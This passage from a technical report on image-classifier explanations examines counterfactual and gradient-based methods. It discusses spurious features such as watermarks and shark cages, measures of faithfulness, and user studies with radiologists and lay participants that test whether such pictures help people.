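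The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 37 percentage points of precision and the robust network lost 17, so the dependence on watermarks is not a side effect of robust training. EfficientNet-B7 was also trained on JFT-300M, a much larger private collection that Boreiko and colleagues suggest contains the same watermarked pictures. However, its training on ImageNet might be enough to explain the effect.

This procedure can miss a faint pattern that an ordinary network relies on but that robust training has removed. The robust network's explanations will not show the pattern, so nobody will think to test for it.

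### Cages and water for "white shark"

Boreiko and colleagues found a second spurious feature in the shark classes. Changing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, but changing it towards "white shark" produced a grid and no shark. Grids appeared very often for "white shark" but not for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". Many training photographs of white sharks include part of the cage that protects the photographer, which may explain the grids.

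The contrast between similar classes strengthens this interpretation, because if the search generally tended to draw grids, they would have appeared for all three. An experiment on test images also supports the watermark finding. A comparable experiment here would add cages to underwater photographs and count how many predictions change to "white shark".

For the same class, the search on Woods and colleagues' network had mostly added water. They reasoned that water fills most of the frame in most shark photographs, but in few other ImageNet classes.

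The two findings are compatible. A positive explanation shows what the photograph lacks, and a coral reef is already under water, so adding more water would probably have done little to raise the classifier's score. The networks and the norms that limited the change also differed. A viewer who saw only the reef could easily conclude that water was unimportant to the classifier.

Someone using heatmaps could also have found the cages, but only with photographs that contained them. Boreiko and colleagues point out that their images revealed the problem without any photograph of a white shark. They mention a third case, in which explanations for "tench", a freshwater fish, contained human features.

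### One change among many

A search returns only one of many possible changes, so repeating it from different starting points is a partial check. Repeating it on different photographs is more informative, since a feature that keeps appearing is unlikely to be an accident of one search. Repetition across photographs revealed both the text and the cages. By contrast, Woods and colleagues base most of their interpretations of individual CIFAR-10 photographs on one explanation per class.

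A more direct remedy is to prevent the search from repeating earlier changes. Delzer and Bender use the smooth counterfactual explorer, introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. After each counterfactual, it locks the directions already used, so the next one must change something else. It is also designed to change only one feature at a time, which makes each picture easier to interpret. In their experiments, Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for every image.

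Repetition does not help if the viewer accepts any result. Boreiko and colleagues list three reasons why an explanation may not be meaningful: the budget was too small, the classifier had not learned the right features, or it had learned spurious ones. They regard these as signs of an imperfect classifier, not as failures of the method. But a search can also stop at a poor local optimum, and a viewer can mistake an artefact for a meaningful pattern. Viewers who treat every strange picture as evidence against the classifier cannot tell from the pictures when an explanation is wrong. The watermark test avoided this problem because precision could have stayed the same, which would have counted against the explanation.

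### High scores without visible features

A high final score does not show that the visible part of a change caused it, even when the classifier is robust. Augustin and colleagues measured the confidence of CIFAR-10 networks on photographs that belonged to none of the ten classes. The average top score was 62.0% for an ordinary network, 55.8% for an adversarially trained one, and 33.9% for one trained with RATIO, which also discourages confidence on unrelated images.

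They then changed the unrelated photographs by an L2 norm of at most 1.0 to raise the networks' confidence, and compared them with unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. For the adversarially trained network, the test image received a higher top score than the altered photograph in only 57.4% of pairs, little better than chance. The figure was 84.3% for RATIO and 1.6% for the ordinary network. Most explanations of these images use much larger changes than an L2 norm of 1.0.

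Neither adversarial training nor RATIO guarantees that confidence comes from features a person would recognise, though RATIO makes this more likely.

### Can someone rewrite the gradient?

A further doubt concerns the gradient itself. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that anyone who can edit a classifier can give its logits almost any gradient without changing a single prediction. The trick relies on the fact that the softmax function ignores any amount added to every logit, even an amount $g(x)$ that varies with the image:

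$$\frac{e^{y_t + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{y_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{y_t}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{y_j}} = s_t$$

In the two-pixel classifier from earlier in the report, the target's logit has a gradient of (3, 4) and the rival's has (0, 0). Adding $100x_1$ to both logits changes the gradients to (103, 4) and (100, 0). A heatmap based on the target's logit would now mark almost only the first pixel, although the classifier gives the same scores as before.

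This manipulation does not affect an explanation that follows the gradient of the softmax score, as the method of Woods and colleagues does. The manipulation leaves the score unchanged at every image, so the score's gradient is unchanged too. In the example, the difference between the two logit gradients is still (3, 4), so the positive and negative explanations do not change. A search that raises or lowers the logit alone would produce misleading explanations, which is another reason to prefer the score.

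*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the difference on VGG19, an ImageNet network. After an alteration that left the softmax scores unchanged, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits were strongly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner. The maps computed from the softmax scores stayed the same.

The training used by Woods and colleagues also discourages a shared function of this kind from arising by itself, because it penalizes steep logit gradients. A small extra penalty on the squares of the logits would discourage it too. Neither penalty prevents someone from altering the network after training.

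Using the score does not solve a related problem. Two classifiers can agree on every real photograph and still respond differently to images that no camera would produce, as the pair with weights (3.5, 3.5) and (−20, 27) did. Someone who could change a classifier's scores on artificial images could therefore change its explanations without affecting its accuracy on real photographs. The explanations would correctly describe the altered classifier but might reveal little about how it handles real photographs.

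*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* also gives a reason why a recognisable gradient may not be faithful. The logits can be read as an implicit model of how likely each picture is within each class. A gradient may then look like an object because it points towards more typical pictures, and typical features need not be the ones that separate the classes. This concern is greatest for explanations based on a single logit, because the softmax score cancels whatever all classes share.

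### When is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals can be solutions to the same optimisation problem, so the formula alone cannot distinguish them. Augustin and colleagues distinguish them by adding an oracle, an ideal observer who always knows the right class. In their definition, an adversarial example changes the classifier's decision, but the oracle would still assign the image to its original class without hesitation. When a large change gives the image clear features of another class, the oracle would change its answer or hesitate, so the image is not adversarial.

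This works well for a horse that turns into a zebra, but less well for the bell pepper. An ideal observer would still see a pepper under the watermark, so the picture counts as adversarial. Yet the watermark is easy to see, and it exposed a fault in three networks. A picture can therefore explain a classifier's decision even if the object hasn't changed, as long as a person can see and name what did change. For someone looking for faults, the most useful pictures may be those in which the object stays the same.

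Even realistic images may not show what the classifier relies on. Delzer and Bender note that adversarial examples also exist among realistic images, as local mistakes by the classifier. Their search therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes it less likely to end at such a mistake. However, the copy may not rely on exactly the same features as the original.

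### True and false counterfactuals

In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual true if the class has changed according to the oracle, and false if it has not. For a classifier of smiles, changing the mouth into a smile gives a true counterfactual. Making a watermark in the corner more opaque gives a false one if this changes the classifier's output to "smiling".

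In this study, "true" and "false" describe the change to the object, not the accuracy of the explanation. If the classifier relies on the watermark, the false counterfactual is the faithful one. Conversely, an image generator might add a smile while faint noise changes the classifier's prediction. That image would count as true even though it misrepresents why the prediction changed. The oracle also cannot distinguish a visible spurious feature from invisible noise, because it would report an unchanged class for both.

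Delzer and Bender used the false counterfactuals to repair classifiers. They built small training sets in which a misleading feature nearly always accompanied the class. For example, 98% of smiling faces carried the more opaque watermark. They trained a classifier on each set and generated counterfactuals for it. A second network, trained on balanced data, served as the oracle. They then added the false counterfactuals to the training set with their original labels and retrained the classifier's last layer.

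| Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 83.9% |

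These figures average the accuracy over the four combinations of class and misleading feature, so a classifier cannot do well by following the misleading feature alone. The follicle data already had an imbalance, and Delzer and Bender created the imbalances in the other datasets. This method had the highest average accuracy of the five repair methods on six of the nine dataset versions. It failed on a version of the tissue data with the imbalance in only one class, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

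The repairs are indirect evidence that the counterfactuals showed what the classifiers relied on. Counterfactuals that changed only irrelevant details would probably not have raised accuracy on the square task from near chance to 94.5%. But the oracle's labels also added information, and the counterfactuals came from a diffusion-based method, not from a fixed-size search along the gradient of a robust classifier.

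Delzer and Bender made heatmaps for the same kinds of classifier, and their results allow a fairer comparison than the lung X-ray because they knew the misleading feature in advance. Individual heatmaps for the smile classifier clearly marked the watermark. It was harder to group many heatmaps to find which images were classified using the misleading feature. The grouping worked well for the squares. For smiles, only 20% of the images in one group belonged there, and for hair colour the grouping was unusable, perhaps because no single region of a face shows gender and the smallest groups contained only ten images. Heatmaps can therefore reveal a misleading feature that occupies a specific part of the image, and the general case against them is weaker than Woods and colleagues suggest.

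### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers often report how many counterfactuals change the classifier's answer, but this number is a poor measure of faithfulness. A convincing picture of a tumour will change the answer of any competent classifier, whatever else that classifier relies on. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) generate counterfactuals without consulting a classifier. They train a model to separate what two sets of medical images have in common from what is specific to each, then swap the specific part. A separately trained classifier gave the intended answer for 91% of the resulting brain scans and 98% of the blood cell images.

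Classifier-guided counterfactuals follow the classifier's shortcuts and calibration errors, which He and Gori consider a weakness. That is a problem for someone who wants to see how a disease changes a scan, but someone inspecting the classifier needs the explanation to reveal those shortcuts. A method that never uses the classifier cannot reveal them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that counterfactuals may not match the model's decision logic, and cites work that ranks faithfulness above plausibility.

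*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses the non-adversarial rate, a measure from earlier work. Among the counterfactuals that change the original classifier's answer, this is the share that also change the answer of a retrained classifier. If 100 counterfactuals change the first classifier's answer and 80 of them also change the second's, the rate is 0.8. A low rate suggests that the counterfactuals depend on accidents of one network's training.

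The measure can err in both directions. Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, as Woods and colleagues note, so noise can pass the test. An image that reveals a fault peculiar to one classifier will fail, even though an inspector may need to find that very fault. The iStockphoto watermark would tend to pass, because networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcut.

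The same paper sets out three conditions that a faithful counterfactual should ideally meet:

1. The changed image is realistic.
2. Realistic images very close to it also receive the new class.
3. The change points in the direction in which the classifier's decision changes fastest.

The second condition is a reason not to stop at the decision boundary, where a tiny further change can restore the original prediction. A search that continues to a fixed perturbation size can move well past the boundary. The paper notes that nobody can check these conditions directly for photographs, because no one can specify the set of realistic images, so it uses the non-adversarial rate as a substitute.

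The two-pixel classifiers show how the first and third conditions can conflict. Realistic images in this example have two equal pixels, so a realistic change must raise or lower both equally. For the robust classifier, with weights (3.5, 3.5), this is also the direction that changes the score fastest, so the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1. For the classifier with weights (−20, 27), the cosine is 0.15. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a realistic change has little effect on the score for its size, and the most effective change produces an unrealistic image. No search can find a counterfactual for that classifier that meets both conditions.

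## Do the explanations help people?

A picture can correctly show what changes a classifier's score and still be of little use to the viewer. Experiments show that people recognise the features a robust network's gradient adds to a photograph at a fixed perturbation size, and that such pictures can help them learn a new visual category. These experiments did not test whether the pictures help people understand the classifier. The most careful test of this used a different kind of counterfactual, which did about as well overall as ordinary examples sorted by the classifier's output.

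### One nodule, emphasised and removed

The lung X-rays in the 2019 paper illustrate how a doctor might use a pair of explanations. Woods and colleagues start from an X-ray in which the network detects a nodule. They make one altered copy that emphasises the nodule and another that removes it, so that the network no longer detects one. This network was more robust than the one whose classification changed with imperceptible speckle, and reversing its classification took a much larger change, concentrated in one place.

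A reader could use the pair to check what the network has taken for a nodule. If the same round shadow grows stronger in one picture and disappears from the other, the network is probably responding to that shadow. If a blood vessel or the edge of a rib disappears instead, the reader has reason to suspect a false alarm. The pair cannot show whether a nodule is dangerous, because Woods and colleagues put benign and malignant nodules in one class. The location of the changes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the network trained on small crops in which any nodule covered the centre and may have learned to associate nodules with that position.

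Woods and colleagues present the pair of pictures as an illustration and report no test with radiologists. From their description, the search for these pictures appears to have stopped when the classifier reached a desired output, rather than when the perturbation reached a fixed size.

### Asking people whether the class has changed

Woods and colleagues did use human judgements in another experiment, but to improve the network. A program altered training images until the network was confident in a wrong class. For each altered image, an annotator then recorded that the object was unchanged, that it no longer belonged to its original class, or that they were unsure. Woods and colleagues added the "unchanged" images to the training set with their original labels and retrained the network from scratch.

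The search for each image stopped when the classifier's confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.5 higher than in any other class. It kept the smallest change that achieved this, so the size of the change was not fixed. With only two classes, as in the X-rays, confidence in the wrong class had to be above 0.75.

| Training set | Images added | Attack ARA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0 | 0.0129 |
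| CIFAR-10, marked "unchanged" by one annotator | 448 | 0.0128 |
| CIFAR-10, marked "unchanged" by either of two | 1,331 | 0.0133 |
| X-rays, original | 0 | 0.00057 |
| X-rays, marked "unchanged" | 46 | 0.00095 |
| X-rays, picked regardless of the annotator's answer | 46 | 0.00049 |

On CIFAR-10, the first 448 images did not change attack ARA, the measure of robustness introduced earlier. The larger set raised it by 3%, or 0.0004, and left accuracy almost the same. The gain is small but probably real, because repeated runs in other experiments on this dataset differed by about 0.0001. Woods and colleagues did not report a CIFAR-10 run with randomly picked images, so the gain may not have depended on the annotators' answers.

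The two annotators gave the same answer for 72 (68%) of the 106 images they both saw. The first marked 61% of all their images "unchanged", and the second about 44%. At those rates, two people answering at random would agree at most about half the time. The annotators agreed more often than that, but they often disagreed about whether a small, strongly altered picture still showed the same object.

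The X-ray result is more striking, since adding 46 images enlarged the training set by 23% and raised attack ARA by two thirds. However, Woods and colleagues measured it on only 48 test images and warn that noise may have inflated it. The comparison with randomly picked images also does not establish how much the altered images themselves contribute. The annotator had marked 46 of 150 images "unchanged", so a random 46 would include only about 14 of these, and the other 32 or so would have labels that the annotator had rejected or doubted. The comparison therefore suggests that doubtful labels are worse than approved ones.

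### Do people see the class that the network sees?

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how people perceive pixel changes within a fixed L2 limit. They altered animal photographs by following the gradients of ordinary and robust networks with the same architecture. Some changes pushed the network away from the photograph's true class, as a negative explanation of that class does. Others pushed it towards one of eight other classes, as a positive explanation does. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

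The largest limit on the changes was an L2 norm of 30, which is an RMSE of 0.077 for these images, almost the same as the 0.075 used for the sandwich. When a robust network pushed the picture away from its true class, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When it pushed the picture towards a chosen class, participants named that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The ordinary network's changes had very little effect in the first case and none in the second. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit, didn't work either.

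This is good evidence that the features in such pictures are more than their makers' wishful interpretation. It also helps in choosing the perturbation size, because people typically needed a change about twice as large as another robust network did before they made as many errors. At a smaller size, a network's score may already have changed while most viewers still see the original object.

The participants saw the altered picture without the original, and nobody asked them what had changed or why the network had classified it as it did. Recognising a dog in an altered photograph of a crab is much easier than working out which features the classifier associates with dogs.

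### Learning from altered pictures

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, came closer to testing usefulness. They raised a robust network's output for the photograph's true class, to make the object easier for people to identify. Their search solves

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; y_t(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{V-1} \sum_{j \neq t} y_j(x+\delta),$$

where $y_t$ is the logit of the true class, $V$ is the number of classes and ε is the budget. With α set to 0, the search raises the true class's logit alone. With α set to 1, it also lowers the average logit of the other classes, and adding the same amount to every logit no longer improves the objective. Apart from using logits instead of the softmax score, this is a positive explanation of the true class at a fixed size.

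In the first experiment, 62 participants had to identify 16 kinds of animal in photographs that appeared for 17 milliseconds. They were right 75% of the time with the original photographs and 84% with versions the network had changed within an L2 budget of 20, which is an RMSE of about 0.05 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the photographs more. The network's changes helped more with difficult photographs. They might help much less if people could look for as long as they liked, since few adults would then confuse a frog with a bird.

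Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth or four types of skin lesion. Participants saw 128 training pictures, with the right answer after each, and then took a test on 40 unaltered pictures. Some groups trained with altered pictures. In the first 16, the changes had an L2 norm of up to 8. This limit halved with each further block of 16 until the last two blocks, which were unaltered. Other groups saw no altered pictures, but began with photographs that were easy according to the network's logits.

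| Training pictures | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, largest changes first | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in mixed order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered but easier on average, in mixed order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and easier, with both effects fading | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Training with altered pictures helped people classify about four more of the 40 test moths correctly and about three more of the 40 skin lesions. Since the test pictures were unaltered, participants must have learned something that applied to ordinary images. For one moth species, the changes enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings, which may have drawn participants' attention to them. In the animal experiment, the changes to a photograph of an antelope blurred or erased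 the buffalo standing behind it.

The fifth row weakens the case for altering the pictures, because selecting easier, unaltered photographs led to the same accuracy. Combining the two techniques gave slightly higher averages, but the improvement over either of the two best single techniques was not statistically significant. The combination did shorten training by 5% to 6% compared with the next fastest group.

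Altered pictures can also mislead people. With large budgets, pictures of harmless moles all turned into smooth, uniform blobs. This emphasises a real difference from melanoma, which tends to be irregular, but it hides how much harmless moles vary. Talbot and colleagues also warn that most of the skin photographs show pale skin, so raising the output for "melanoma" may make a lesion look more like melanoma does on pale skin. Someone inspecting the classifier would want to see that bias, but a medical student might mistake it for a fact about the disease.

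### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Cohen and colleagues asked doctors about a classifier's predictions. They tested the short autoencoder videos described earlier, which mostly show the prediction falling. This method is related to the fixed-size method, but it does not fix the size of the change in the pixels.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each assessed 240 X-rays. The classifier had predicted one of six conditions for every X-ray, and half of its predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three gradient heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A helpful explanation would raise their confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong ones.

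Compared with the heatmaps, the videos slightly raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions, by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The videos therefore didn't make the radiologists better at noticing the classifier's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of overconfidence, but add that some predictions counted as wrong may have been correct and the labels mistaken.

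*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, gives results for particular conditions. The videos worked best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port. Negative explanations are supposed to help by exposing mistakes like this. However, the result for masses is likely to be partly luck, because it was the best of six and there were only 20 correct and 20 wrong predictions for each condition.

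One radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung because the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The other noted that the classifier had correctly predicted "mass" in two cases, apparently without using some large masses. Both preferred the videos to the heatmaps.

The study has three weaknesses as evidence that the explanations help. One reader's initials match those of a co-author, so the readers may not have been independent. The radiologists never rated a prediction without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either kind was better than none. And encoding and decoding the X-rays with the autoencoder changed the classifier's predictions before the video began, lowering the average from 0.61 to 0.49 for X-rays labelled as showing a mass.

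### Eye doctors and realistic images

The Tübingen researchers who study retinal images have mostly tested whether their counterfactuals look right to experts. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) consider robust networks' loss of accuracy unacceptable in clinical practice. Ilanchezian and colleagues later combined an ordinary classifier, a robust one and a diffusion model, using the cone projection described earlier. The resulting images show a healthy retina with signs of disease added, or a diseased one with them removed.

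Ophthalmologists and AI researchers did an odd-one-out task in which they tried to spot the generated pictures among real ones. They could not do this for colour photographs of the retina. Viewers could also classify the counterfactuals as healthy or diseased as well as they could real photographs. For optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina, experts identified the generated pictures more often than chance.

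An earlier study, *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, asked five ophthalmologists to tell real OCT images from counterfactuals made by a different kind of generator. They were right 76.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of them scored 98% and 94% by looking at the background of the images, so the other three must have averaged about 64%. All five found the layers of the retina highly realistic.

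These results matter for teaching and for explaining a disease to patients, the uses that Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest. They provide little evidence about whether a doctor would understand the classifier better, because a lesion can look convincing even if the classifier doesn't use it. The earlier ratings of the L1, L1.5 and L2 pictures have the same limitation, although they at least concerned pixel changes with a fixed budget.

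Recent medical papers also evaluate counterfactuals without testing them on people. Kelly and colleagues want to help a doctor who is surprised that a classifier has missed a tumour. For 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin, they measured whether the classifier's answer changed and how close the new picture was to the original. He and Gori used automatic measures of image quality and a separate classifier's accuracy. These measurements can't show whether a doctor would draw the right conclusion.

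### Can people find a classifier's bias?

Boreiko and colleagues discovered the "granny smith" watermark by examining their own pictures, so they had no comparison group to show how often people would find such a bias without the pictures. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using different counterfactuals and a classifier whose biases they knew.

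Sixt and colleagues created pictures of two imaginary animals built from eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. When the legs were hard to judge, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Rounder blocks were also more common in clear examples of Stretchy. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to confirm which ones consistently affected the classifier.

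The classifier was an invertible network, which converts a picture $x$ into a list of features $z$ and can convert any such list back into a picture. Its logit is $w \cdot z + b$, so a counterfactual is the picture whose features are

$$z' = z + a\,w,$$

which changes the logit by $a \lVert w \rVert^2$. Positive and negative values of $a$ move the picture towards opposite classes. This method fixes the change in the logit and lets the size of the change in the picture vary. Like a search along a robust classifier's gradient, it needs no second model.

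Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 online participants to one of three groups and specified their main statistical tests in advance. One group saw counterfactuals. Another saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how confident the classifier was in each class. The third saw highlighted regions that represented concepts the network had supposedly learned. After a tutorial, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the share of correct answers for the first two groups, excluding people who misunderstood the task.

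| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Grid of examples (71 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Relevant | 100% | 86% |
| Colour of the animal | Relevant | 82% | 59% |
| Shape of the blocks | Relevant | 90% | 93% |
| Colour of the background | Irrelevant | 79% | 96% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71% | 70% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not significant (p = 0.44). The counterfactuals did help people notice the colour of the animal, the bias that was hardest to find in the grid. They also led more people to wrongly believe that the background mattered. The group with highlighted concepts averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

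The mistakes about the background came from faint changes in the counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the shift, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Their conclusion had some basis, because changing the background alone reversed 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. But the background's effect had no consistent direction, which a viewer could not see from a few pictures.

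Explanations with a fixed L2 norm may cause more of these mistakes because they tend to spread changes over the background. An L1.5 norm might reduce them. Researchers could test this by training a robust classifier on the same animals and comparing its positive and negative explanations with the grid. Sixt and colleagues released their dataset and study materials, and estimated that comparing one new kind of explanation with the grid would cost about £1,400.

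Their participants' written answers also show a problem that better pictures might not solve. Many people expected a relevant attribute to fit every example. When they saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, they decided colour could not matter, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the bias. Others noticed that Peekies were blue more often and found the bias. Someone looking for a spurious feature in a set of positive explanations also needs to look for a tendency, because the feature may appear in only some of them.

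People who find a bias in a model may not act on it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether a model was fit for use, and participants approved it even when they knew it was biased.
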